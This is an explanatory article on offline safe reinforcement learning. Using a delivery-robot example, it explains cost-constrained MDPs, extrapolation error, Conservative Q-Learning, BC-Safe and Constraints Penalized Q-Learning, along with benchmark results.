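# Offline safe reinforcement learning: conservative value estimates, constrained decision transformers and the evidence that they keep to a cost limit

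## Learning from a fixed log under a cost budget

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for settings where acting badly does harm. An algorithm uses only a fixed log of past behaviour to learn a rule for choosing actions, and it cannot test the rule before someone puts it to use. The rule has to do well on some measure of success while keeping a separate count of harm within a limit.

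Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a program by letting it act and adjusting it according to the results. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example where this is unacceptable, because clinicians hesitate to treat a patient even with a fully trained program and would not use a partly trained one. Hospitals do, however, have records of how past patients were treated. Driving is similar, since there are plenty of recordings but little tolerance for experiments.

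### A delivery robot and its log

Suppose a robot carries parcels along the corridors of a large building. Its *state* at each moment consists of its position, its speed and its distances to whatever is nearby. Its *action* is a steering angle and a speed. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for each state. One run from the depot to the last door is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions in that run is a *trajectory*.

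The robot earns *reward* for each parcel it delivers, and more if the parcel arrives early. It incurs a *cost* of 1 every time it touches a person, a trolley or a wall. The building's manager permits 10 contacts per run, so the cost budget, written κ, is 10.

Contacts are counted separately from the reward, rather than subtracted from it as a penalty, mostly because nobody knows how many parcels a contact is worth. A manager who could not put a number on that can still set a limit of ten contacts a run.

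The log holds a few thousand past runs. People with joysticks drove some of them, and two older control programs drove the rest. Researchers call whatever produced a log the *behaviour policy*, even when it is a mixture like this one that nobody can reconstruct. Each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward, the cost and the next state. Some runs had far more than ten contacts, and some of those were among the fastest.

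The standard model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) In the notation of Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is to find the policy that solves

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where τ is an episode, R(τ) its total reward, C(τ) its total cost, and E the average over all the episodes the policy would produce. Many papers also apply a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. This changes what a budget means. With γ = 0.99, a contact at step 300 counts as about a twentieth of a contact, and a discounted total of 10 is no longer ten contacts.

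### How strict is the limit?

The CMDP constrains only the expected value of C(τ), so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the limit in most runs. If the manager's limit is 10 contacts per run, a robot that makes 11 contacts in ten runs out of eleven and none in the other satisfies the constraint, because its average is exactly 10.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) isolates the effect in a small example. At each step the agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or right, which brings neither and ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If damage must only average 5 or less, a best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, but by a short calculation the random one does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of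 its episodes.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven ways of writing a safety constraint. For logged data it is enough to separate three strengths:

- **On average.** The mean cost over many episodes is at most κ. This is the CMDP above.
- **In nearly every episode.** The probability that an episode stays within its limit is at least 1 − δ, for a small δ such as 0.05. The strictest version sets δ to zero.
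- **At every step.** No single moment may be unsafe, whatever happened before. For the robot: never closer than 20 centimetres to a person. There is no budget to save up and spend.

A limit on the average number of contacts also limits the probability of contact, but it can be stricter than necessary. The chance that a run contains any contact cannot exceed the expected number of contacts, so an average budget of 0.05 contacts per run guarantees that at least 95% of runs are without contact. But that budget also rules out a robot that has no contacts in 96% of runs and five in each of the others, since its average is 0.2. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a suitable cost function can imply the probability constraint, but the two problems are not equivalent.

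Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint on the average *soft* and a constraint at every step *hard*. They use the soft kind, as most offline work has done. Some recent papers use stricter constraints. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines a function h that must not rise above zero in any state, and compares this with the older limit on expected cost. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the expected cost but sets the budget to zero. Because cost is never negative, an average of zero means that a costly episode or step has probability zero. Limits on the average, on each episode and on each step are therefore equivalent when the budget κ is zero, but they differ for any κ above zero.

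The average is popular largely because it is convenient. As Wachi and colleagues note, an expected total of costs has the same mathematical form as an expected total of rewards, so the same algorithms can estimate both. In standard usage, which Haroon and Fleming (2026) follow in *Certified Safety Curation*, an episode is unsafe when its cost exceeds the budget, and a policy is safe when its mean cost stays within the budget. Calling a policy safe can therefore hide the fact that many of its episodes are unsafe.

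### Actions the log does not contain

To choose well, the robot needs to know what an action leads to over the rest of the run, beyond the next second. A *Q-function* supplies this. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The algorithm learns it, usually as a neural network, from a consistency condition called the Bellman equation:

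Q(s, a) = r + γ × the average of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Training goes through the log entry by entry and moves the left side towards the right. The network that learns this value is the reward critic. A second network, the cost critic, learns future cost in the same way, with c in place of r.

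The right side asks for the value of a′, which is the action the *new* policy would take. The log may contain no instance of it. Suppose the robot reaches a doorway with a person standing in it, and the reward critic holds these estimates:

| Action at the doorway | Times in the log | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and edge past | 400 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Wait for the person to move | 250 | 4 | 3.9 |
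| Cut through at full speed | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The two estimates with data behind them are close. The third is whatever the network outputs for an input unlike any it trained on. It might as easily have been −3, which would have done no harm, but the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so it selects errors on the high side. These errors also spread to earlier steps. If the step before the doorway brings a reward of 1, its estimated value becomes 1 + 8 = 9 (taking γ as 1) when the true value is 6. The corridor that leads to the doorway then looks attractive too, as does the corridor before it.

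Actions like the full-speed dash are *out-of-distribution* actions. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the false values such actions receive. They list missing data as one cause and sparse data as another. For example, if the log contains a single pass through a swing door that happened to be open, the learned value is computed as if the door were always open. A third cause is that training makes value estimates most accurate for the states and actions that are common in the log, which may not be the ones the new policy reaches.

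The experiments used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and DDPG, a common algorithm with one network for the policy and one for the Q-function. In one test, two copies of the algorithm learned at the same time from the same stream of data, but only one controlled the robot. The other copy ended up much worse in every trial. In another test, the algorithm trained on a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

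Unlike any offline method, the copy in control could try the actions it overrated, and the poor results brought its estimates down. Online, overestimating an action leads the agent to explore it. With a fixed log, the agent gets no new results that could correct the 8 in the table.

Forbidding every departure from the log would remove the problem, but also most of the benefit of offline learning. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, because a policy can only beat the log by doing something the log does not do. Methods therefore differ mainly in how they limit departures. Some keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, and others, such as Conservative Q-Learning, lower the reward estimates of actions the data do not support.

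### Why errors in cost are harder to forgive

Adding 3 to every reward estimate at the doorway changes them to 8.2, 6.9 and 11, which are all wrong, but their ranking stays the same. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates far from the truth can still improve a policy if they preserve the order of the actions. Cost estimates must be close to their true values, because the algorithm compares them with a fixed number.

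If a policy's true cost is 11 contacts per run and the limit κ is 10, an estimate of 12 correctly puts the policy over budget, while an estimate of 9 wrongly puts it within budget. The verdict depends on which side of the limit the estimate falls, so an estimate of 9.9 is more harmful than one of 14 even though it is closer to the true cost. Overestimates can also do harm, since a policy with a true cost of 9 and an estimate of 11 gives up reward unnecessarily. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same contrast and conclude that policies trained offline tend to be either unsafe or overcautious.

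An error shared by all the actions doesn't change their ranking by reward, but an error on a single action can reverse it, as the 8 in the doorway did. Both kinds of error harm cost estimation.

In most methods with critics the comparison with κ does its work through a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ. It turns the constrained problem into one without a constraint, in which the policy maximises

estimated reward − λ × (estimated cost − κ)

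so that λ acts as a price per contact. Say a fast route brings a reward of 8 and 12 contacts, and a slow route a reward of 5 and 6 contacts. The term in κ is the same for both and drops out. At λ = 0.3 the fast route scores 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 and the slow one 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, and the policy goes fast. At λ = 0.6 the scores are 0.8 and 1.4, and it goes slow. Nobody has to guess the price. After each round of training the algorithm raises λ if the estimated cost exceeds κ, and lowers it, though never below zero, if the estimate falls short.

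If the estimated cost is 9 but the true cost is 11, λ falls when it should rise, because the estimate is below the limit of 10. Contacts are then penalized less, so the next policy accepts more of them. λ keeps falling as long as the estimate stays below 10. Wu and colleagues note that, for a policy with a fixed estimated cost, the λ that solves the dual problem jumps from zero just below the limit to infinity just above it.

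When a policy chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate is likely to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal probability, so that each is right on average. The lower estimate is 4 in three cases out of four, and its mean is 4.5. Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward similarly leads to an overestimate of reward.

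In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested the cost critics of two established safe-learning algorithms. They ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes to find its true cost and compared the result with the critic's estimate. The estimates were consistently too low across the environments they tried. Wu and colleagues found the same with a third algorithm, which also complied poorly with the limit. Both teams worked online, where fresh data keeps arriving, so they measured an easier case than learning from a fixed log. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) extends the argument to logs, and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still gives underestimated cost as the reason why algorithms that learn from older data with a Lagrange multiplier often exceed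 their budgets.

Offline, the bias is not necessarily downward, because a critic's estimate for an unfamiliar action can be too high or too low. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both policies that exceed the budget and policies that hardly use it.

A common defence is to make the cost estimate *conservative*, that is, deliberately too high. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics from different starting points and use the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If three critics' estimates are 7, 9 and 11, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation about 1.6. With a multiple of 2, the conservative estimate is 12.3, which puts the policy that had looked acceptable over budget. The correction is smaller where the critics' estimates are closer together. It lowers reward because it also rules out policies whose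 true cost is within κ.

### Imitation, plain and filtered

All of these problems come from estimating values and then optimising against the estimates. *Behaviour cloning* (BC) instead trains a network to reproduce the logged action in each logged state, much like training a network to label photographs. It does not estimate values or maximise over them, so the false 8 at the doorway does not affect its actions.

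However, a clone learns to imitate all the runs in its log, including those with 30 contacts. Its mistakes also compound. One mistake can take the robot to a spot that no logged run reached, where its training is no guide and further mistakes become likely. Levine and colleagues give the known bound on these errors. If a clone errs with probability ε on logged states, the number of errors in an episode of H steps can grow in proportion to H²ε, compared with Hε if an expert could also label the states that the clone itself reaches. For 100 steps and one error in a thousand, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1.

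*BC-Safe* discards every logged episode that went over the budget and clones the behaviour in the rest. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, on a task where a simulated two-legged runner must respect a speed limit, a clone of the whole log incurred 13.1 times the permitted cost. BC-Safe incurred 0.54 times the permitted cost and earned only about a tenth less reward. Haroon and Fleming found BC-Safe within budget on 12 of 15 tasks. But on one hard driving task in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, its cost was more than three times the budget. BC-Safe also requires knowing whether each logged episode stayed within budget, which is easy in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

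The larger objection to BC-Safe is that it discards useful data. A logged run might cross the building at record speed but make 14 contacts, all of them in one crowded lobby. The filter would discard the whole run. Another run might cross the lobby carefully but move needlessly slowly everywhere else, and the filter would keep all of it. The best policy would cross the lobby as the second run did and the rest of the building as the first did. Xu and colleagues call this *stitching*, and argue that a good offline method should be able to do it with both safe and unsafe runs. BC-Safe can combine only the runs it keeps, and it cannot tell the good parts of those runs from the bad. It therefore serves as a baseline, since a method that cannot beat it has gained nothing from its added complexity. The constrained decision transformer also learns by imitation, but it gives the network the reward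 and cost still to come as inputs, so that it can learn from the high-cost runs too.

### Two normalised scores

Rewards on different tasks come in different units, so papers rescale them. With R the policy's average reward, and R_min and R_max the lowest and highest rewards on record,

normalised reward = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = C / κ

where C is the policy's average cost per episode. A tiny added constant prevents division by zero when κ is 0. If recorded runs of the robot earned between 20 and 120, a policy that earns 95 has a normalised reward of 75. If it makes 8 contacts a run, its normalised cost is 0.8. Some tables print the reward as a fraction, 0.75. The benchmark takes R_min and R_max from fixed values for each task, whereas the paper on the constrained decision transformer takes them from the particular dataset, so a reward of 75 in one paper is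 not always a 75 in another.

By convention, a policy is safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. The transformer paper also gives the usual ranking, in which any safe policy ranks above any unsafe one, safe policies are ordered by highest reward, and unsafe ones by lowest cost. A policy with a cost of 0.99 and almost no reward therefore ranks above one with a cost of 1.01 and a high reward. Because C is an average, the robot's 0.8 could mean 8 contacts in every run, or none in nine runs out of ten and 80 in the other.

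## Conservative Q-Learning and actions the data do not support

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) changes how the reward critic learns so that an action missing from the log, like the full-speed dash through the doorway, does not get the highest estimate by accident. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues designed it for tasks with a reward and no cost (*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

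### The three terms of the loss

An ordinary critic trains by shrinking the squared difference between its estimate and the Bellman target, r + γQ(s′, a′). CQL adds two terms. In each round of training, the new critic minimises

α × ( E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ × E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

All the averages are over states in the log. E_μ averages over actions drawn from a distribution μ, which gives more probability to actions the current policy is likely to choose. E_β averages over the actions in the log. The coefficient α ≥ 0 weights the two new terms.

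Minimising the loss lowers the estimates of actions the policy is likely to choose, through the E_μ[Q] term, and raises the estimates of logged actions, because E_β[Q] is subtracted. For an action that is common in both the policy and the log, the two effects roughly cancel. The squared term is the usual Bellman error, which ties the estimates of logged actions to the rewards that followed them.

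### How far each estimate moves

If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, calculus gives the exact answer. Write π_β(a|s) for the share of the log's visits to state s in which the action was a, and μ(a|s) for the same action's share under μ. Leaving out a factor that is the same for every action in the state, Q(s, a) enters the loss as

α × (μ(a|s) − π_β(a|s)) × Q(s, a) + ½ × π_β(a|s) × (Q(s, a) − target)²

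Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives

α × (μ(a|s) − π_β(a|s)) + π_β(a|s) × (Q(s, a) − target) = 0

and therefore

Q(s, a) = target − α × (μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

Suppose the delivery robot stands at the entrance to a lobby. In the log it went straight across 80% of the time, along the wall 19% of the time and round by a side passage 1% of the time. The current critic happens to rate the side passage highly, so the policy takes it 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. With μ equal to the policy and α = 0.1:

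| Action | Share in log | Share in policy | μ/π_β − 1 | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.875 | +0.09 |
| Along the wall | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.47 | +0.05 |
| Side passage | 0.01 | 0.80 | 79 | −7.9 |

The estimate for the side passage falls by 7.9, and the estimates for the other two actions rise slightly. The average for this state falls by 6.3 when weighted by the policy's shares. It doesn't change when weighted by the log's shares, because the two small rises exactly offset 1% of 7.9. In the next round the policy will probably take the side passage less often, and the penalty will shrink as it does. The penalty reaches zero when the policy's shares match the log's.

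The formula divides by π_β, so it is undefined for an action that never occurs in the log. No squared Bellman error term stops the estimate for such an action from falling, so in a table it would fall forever. The paper's derivation assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in every logged state, and the paper suggests clamping estimates that leave the possible range. A neural network, by contrast, shares its parameters among all actions, so lowering the estimate for the dash through the doorway also lowers the estimates for similar actions in the log, and the Bellman error on those actions counteracts the drop.

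In practice, the most common version of the algorithm sets μ to the distribution that weights each action by the exponential of its current estimate, rather than to the policy itself. This turns E_μ[Q] into log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smoothed maximum. At the doorway the estimates were 5.2, 3.9 and 8, so 93% of the downward push falls on the action estimated at 8. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the program can't sum over all of them, so it estimates the sum from ten random actions and ten sampled from the policy. Kumar and colleagues needed to add about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

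### What the lower bound covers

The word "conservative" in the name refers to a theorem. Let V(s) be the true value of following the policy π from state s, and let V̂(s) be the critic's version of it, the average of its estimates weighted by how often π takes each action. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every state s in the log,

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α × [(I − γP)⁻¹ D](s) + [(I − γP)⁻¹ E](s)

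D(s) is the policy's average of π/π_β − 1 in state s, which comes to 63 in the lobby. It is never negative, and it is zero only where π matches the log. E(s) is the sampling error

E(s) = C × R_max / ((1 − γ) × √n(s))

where n(s) counts the log's visits to the state, R_max is the largest possible reward and C depends on δ and on how noisy the rewards and transitions are. P holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under π. The factor (I − γP)⁻¹ adds up a quantity over the present step and all later ones, with the usual discount.

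So the theorem bounds the policy's average value in a state. It doesn't bound the estimate of each action, and in the lobby two of the three estimates went up. Dropping E_β[Q] from the loss would give a bound for every action, but a much lower one. The theorem also requires μ to equal π, the critic to be a table, and every action to have a positive share in the log. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear critics and, under simplifying assumptions, to some neural networks, but leave a rigorous treatment of deep networks to future work. The theorem covers only states in the log, so it gives no bound for a robot that drifts into a corner no logged run visited.

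V̂ is guaranteed to lie below V only if α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, C = 1 and 10,000 visits to each state, E(s) is 1, so the guarantee holds if α × D(s) is at least 1 in every state. For the lobby's D of 63, an α of 0.016 is enough. A policy that stays close to the log might have a D of 0.05, which requires an α of at least 20. Where the policy copies the log exactly, D is zero and no α is enough. Choosing α this way also requires knowing C, which nobody does for a real building, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why CQL should work than for guaranteeing that a particular critic's estimates lie below the true values.

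Kumar and colleagues tested the bound on three logs of a simulated one-legged hopper by subtracting the policy's true value from the critic's prediction. CQL underestimated the true value by 43, 11 and 7, and the version without E_β[Q] underestimated it by 151, 23 and 157. Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of 20 critics, a standard guard against overestimation, still overestimated it by between about 2,500 and 885,000.

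### The results in 2020

The main tests used D4RL, a public collection of logs, mostly from simulated robots. Random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

CQL roughly equalled the best earlier methods on logs from a single policy and beat them on logs that mixed policies. On logs that combined random and expert runs of a two-legged walker, it scored 91.1, and the next best method scored 2.7. In a set of mazes, a four-legged robot has to join pieces of different logged runs to reach the goal. This is called stitching, and imitating whole runs can't achieve it. CQL scored between 53.7 and 61.2 on the medium mazes and about 15 on the large ones. Every other method scored 0 on these mazes, except for a score of 8 on one medium maze.

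CQL's results for a robot hand with 24 joints were weaker than the paper's summary suggests. CQL beat behaviour cloning on the logs of human demonstrations, but it scored under 10 on three of those four tasks. On one log that mixed demonstrations with data from a cloned policy, behaviour cloning scored 56.9 and CQL about 40.

### Two other defences

Earlier methods restricted the policy and left the critic's loss unchanged. In Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), Fujimoto and colleagues train a generative model on the log to propose several plausible actions for the current state. A second network may adjust each one slightly, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest estimate. With one candidate and no adjustment, this is nearly behaviour cloning, and with unlimited candidates and adjustments it approaches ordinary Q-learning. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping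 Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) introduces BEAR, which loosens the restriction. Keeping the policy close to the log's proportions works poorly when the log is nearly random, because the policy must then be nearly random too. BEAR therefore aims to forbid only actions whose share in the log is below some threshold, and lets the policy choose freely among the rest. With a threshold of 5%, the robot in the lobby could go along the wall every time but could never take the side passage. Because the true behaviour policy is unknown, BEAR compares samples of actions and enforces this rule only approximately. Restricting the policy also does nothing to correct the critic. The CQL paper found that when BEAR was trained on a log of expert hopping, its critic came to give the best of a set of random actions a higher estimate than the expert's, by a growing margin, and its policy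 eventually got worse.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates unseen actions during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) learns a separate value V(s) from logged actions alone and uses V(s′) in the Bellman target in place of Q(s′, a′). V(s) is an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives extra weight to the actions whose estimates lie above it. At a level of 0.5 it is the ordinary mean over the logged actions, and as the level approaches 1 it approaches the highest value among them, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. For the doorway's two logged actions, the mean is 4.7 and the expectile at level 0.9 is 5.1, and the false 8 affects neither. The policy then imitates the log, but with more weight on actions whose Q is above V. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes that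 weight as exp(β × (Q − V)), where β sets how selective the imitation is. IQL can still be sensitive to implementation choices. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five changes, including a higher expectile level, that each cut its total score by 14 to 17%.

### Too much pessimism

CQL is no longer among the strongest methods on D4RL. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared nine methods on 29 of its tasks. Dividing their totals by the number of tasks gives these averages for five of them:

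| Method | Locomotion (15 tasks) | Robot hand (8) | Maze (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| EPQ | 79.6 | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

CPQL is Kim and Oh's own method, so its lead deserves some caution. The CQL scores for the hand and the mazes match those in the 2020 paper. EPQ, which comes from another group, also beats CQL in all three columns. It keeps CQL's penalty but applies it selectively, in states where the log covers the actions poorly. Both methods were built to reduce CQL's pessimism, and their gain of 12 to 16 points in locomotion gives some idea of how much that pessimism lowered CQL's scores.

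The excess arises because the penalty in the formula for the table depends on an action's *share* of the log rather than on how much data there is about it. If the log holds 10,000 visits to the lobby, the side passage appears 100 times. With 100 million visits, it appears a million times and its value is known almost exactly, but at the same shares and the same α, the penalty still lowers its estimate by 7.9. An appendix to the CQL paper describes a variant that divides by the number of examples, so that the penalty vanishes as data accumulates, but the main experiments didn't use it.

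CQL therefore penalises good actions more heavily when the log contains a lot of poor behaviour. Suppose there are ten possible actions, an expert always takes the best one, and the rest of the log is random. If the expert supplies half the log, the best action has a share of 0.55, and a policy that always takes it incurs a penalty of 0.8α per step. If the expert supplies only 5%, the share is 0.145 and the penalty rises to 5.9α, although the action and its true value are the same. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports this effect on logs of a walker and a runner, where CQL's scores fell as the proportion of random data rose.

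Lowering α is the obvious remedy, but Kim and Oh, like several teams before them, found that small changes in α can change CQL's score a great deal. Kumar and colleagues had already met this problem and had the program adjust α automatically, raising it whenever the gap between the smoothed maximum and the logged average exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the estimates fell to around minus one million. With a threshold of 10, the estimates of some critics trained on human demonstrations diverged upwards past a million. The team chose 5 for those tasks and 10 for locomotion by looking at the critic's predictions on the log, without running the policy. The same check would be possible on a real log, but it only catches failures this large.

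CPQL addresses the pessimism by changing the Bellman target. CQL's target uses one logged reward and then the critic's estimate for an action the new policy would take, whereas CPQL follows the logged run for up to five steps and blends in the rewards recorded there. The λ in the paper's title is the weight of that blend and is unrelated to the multiplier on cost. In the idealised case, the critic then learns the value of a policy that follows the logged behaviour with probability λ and the new policy otherwise. Unfamiliar actions influence the target less, so a small α is enough, and the scores depended less on its exact value. The drawback is that the critic relies on the later actions in the log, and Kim and Oh say that performance may suffer on low-quality data.

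### A low reward estimate is no statement about harm

CQL's loss does not include cost, and Xu and colleagues also note that its penalties serve only reward maximisation. Suppose that in the lobby, going straight across leads to a contact one time in four, while the side passage is always empty. CQL raises the estimate for going straight across by 0.09 and lowers the estimate for the side passage by 7.9. It would make the same changes if the side passage were the dangerous route, because they depend only on how often each action occurs in the data.

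Avoiding unfamiliar actions gives some protection if the people who produced the log drove carefully, because the policy stays close to what they did. But some of the fastest runs in the delivery robot's log went far over the cost limit. The actions in those runs have high rewards and plenty of data behind them, so CQL does not steer the policy away from them. If contacts are common in the log, a larger α makes this worse, because the added pessimism pulls the policy closer to the mix of actions in the log.

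The CQL paper also proves a "safe policy improvement" result, which guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy earns at most a stated amount less *reward* than the behaviour policy. The guarantee does not limit cost, so a robot could meet it while making twice as many contacts as it did under the behaviour policy.

Subtracting harm from the reward, say half a point per contact, and running CQL on the result would still not settle whether the robot keeps to its budget, because the lower bound would apply to the combined score. If that bound is 4 and the budget is 10 contacts, the robot might earn a reward of 5 with no contacts or a reward of 12 with 14 contacts. Ignoring discounting, both give a combined score of 5, but the second exceeds the budget.

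Checking a policy against a cost budget requires a cost critic that tends to overestimate cost. If CQL's loss were applied unchanged to a critic that predicts contacts, it would underestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions. Xu and colleagues argue that reversing the loss's signs doesn't work either, because that would also inflate the cost of familiar actions whenever the policy chooses them.

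## Constraints Penalized Q-Learning and unfamiliar actions treated as unsafe

The simplest way to give an offline method a cost budget is to train a cost critic alongside its reward critic and use a Lagrange multiplier to set the weight on cost. BCQ-Lag adds these to BCQ, which chooses among actions proposed by a model trained on the log. BEAR-Lag adds them to BEAR, which tries to forbid only actions that are rare in the log. Xu and colleagues built both as baselines for their own method, Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ). Liu and colleagues later rebuilt them for their benchmark with a multiplier that reacts faster. An ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, so it responds late and overshoots. The faster version also responds to the size of the current violation and to how quickly the cost is changing.

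### Two constraints that can conflict

Xu and colleagues write the combined problem as

maximise E[Q_r(s, a)] subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ κ and D(π, π_β) ≤ ξ

Q_r and Q_c are the reward critic and the cost critic, and the averages are taken over logged states and the policy's actions. D measures how far the policy π is from the behaviour policy π_β, and ξ is a small number. They object that a policy close to partly unsafe logged behaviour will itself be partly unsafe, so there may be no policy that satisfies both constraints.

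Suppose half of the delivery robot's logged runs were fast, with 30 contacts each, and half were slow, with 4. Treat the driving style as a single choice at the start of a run. A policy that copies this mix averages 17 contacts per run. To bring the average down to 10, a policy can drive fast in at most 23% of runs. If D is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, moving from 50% to 23% gives a divergence of 0.15. No policy then satisfies both constraints with ξ = 0.1, but some do with ξ = 0.2. Deleting the fast runs, as BC-Safe does, would also end the conflict, but the policy could no longer learn from them about earning reward.

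The argument fits methods that match the log's proportions, and it is weaker against the two baselines. BEAR permits any action with a reasonable share in the log, so a robot that always drives slowly would satisfy it in principle. BCQ draws several candidate actions. With ten candidates from an evenly mixed log, all ten are fast only once in 1,024 draws, so the policy nearly always has a slow one to choose. (In the BEAR paper, Kumar and colleagues still consider BCQ too restrictive, because its scores on logs of mediocre behaviour often tracked those of plain imitation.)

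BEAR-Lag had the more practical problem of balancing two multipliers, one for the cost limit and one that BEAR already uses to keep the policy's actions close to those in the log. Xu and colleagues saw the multipliers rise alternately as the policy broke one constraint and then the other, until reward had little weight in the policy's objective.

Later evidence suggests that penalizing cost can work if training is stable. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods on eight tasks from the benchmark with a tight cost limit of 5. BEAR-Lag incurred between 7 and 30 times the limit on seven tasks and earned almost no reward on the eighth. Their own method, O3SRL, stayed within the limit on average on all eight, although, like BEAR-Lag, it combines a Lagrange multiplier with an offline algorithm that stays close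 to the logged data.

O3SRL chooses among five fixed prices between 0 and 5 instead of nudging one price up and down. In each round it gives every log entry a new reward,

r − λ × (c − (1 − γ)κ)

and trains the policy on that reward for ten steps. The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the budget over the episode, and comes to 0.05 per step for κ = 5 and γ = 0.99. Prices at which the policy scores badly then become more likely in later rounds. A policy that overspends scores worst at high prices, so overspending makes high prices more common. The method never has to estimate a policy's cost separately and compare it with κ.

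Some runs still exceed the budget even when the average cost is below it. On a simulated drone task, O3SRL's normalised cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. Costs cannot be negative, so two runs must have had a cost near zero and the other a cost of about twice the budget.

### How CPQ excludes unfamiliar actions

CPQ drops both the closeness constraint and the multiplier on cost. It raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the budget κ, so a single comparison with the budget excludes both actions known to be harmful and actions on which the log contains little data.

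To recognise unfamiliar actions, CPQ first trains a *conditional variational autoencoder* on the log. One half of this network, the encoder, turns a state and an action into a code, which consists of a few numbers, each with a mean m and a standard deviation σ. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the action from the code. Training favours accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Familiar actions should therefore have codes near that distribution. For a code of one number, the KL divergence from it is

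½ × (m² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An action with m = 0.3 and σ = 0.9 has a divergence of 0.06, and an action with m = 3 and σ = 0.5 has a divergence of 4.8. With a threshold of 1, CPQ would flag only the second. BCQ uses a similar network to propose actions, whereas CPQ uses it to check actions that the policy has already proposed. The check can fail because the encoder never trains on actions missing from the log and could give one of them an ordinary code.

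The cost critic then minimises

E[ (Q_c(s, a) − target)² ] − α × E_ν[Q_c(s, a)]

where ν is the distribution of flagged actions. The squared term is the usual Bellman error on the log, and subtracting the other term makes the critic raise its estimates for flagged actions. In practice the program samples several actions from the policy and keeps those over the threshold. If there are none, only the Bellman error remains. The weight α grows as long as the average estimate for flagged actions is below 1.5κ, which is 15 contacts for the robot.

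The reward critic learns from a filtered target:

Q_r(s, a) = r + γ × the average of [Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ] × Q_r(s′, a′)

The square bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the doorway example, the reward critic wrongly gave the full-speed dash a value of 8. Suppose the policy chooses the dash half the time and edges past, which has a value of 5.2, the other half. If the step before the doorway earns 1 and γ is 1, its ordinary target is 1 + 4 + 2.6 = 7.6. Once the dash has an estimated cost of 15, its bracket is 0, so its 8 counts as 0. The target falls to 3.6, and the false value no longer spreads to the corridor that leads to the doorway.

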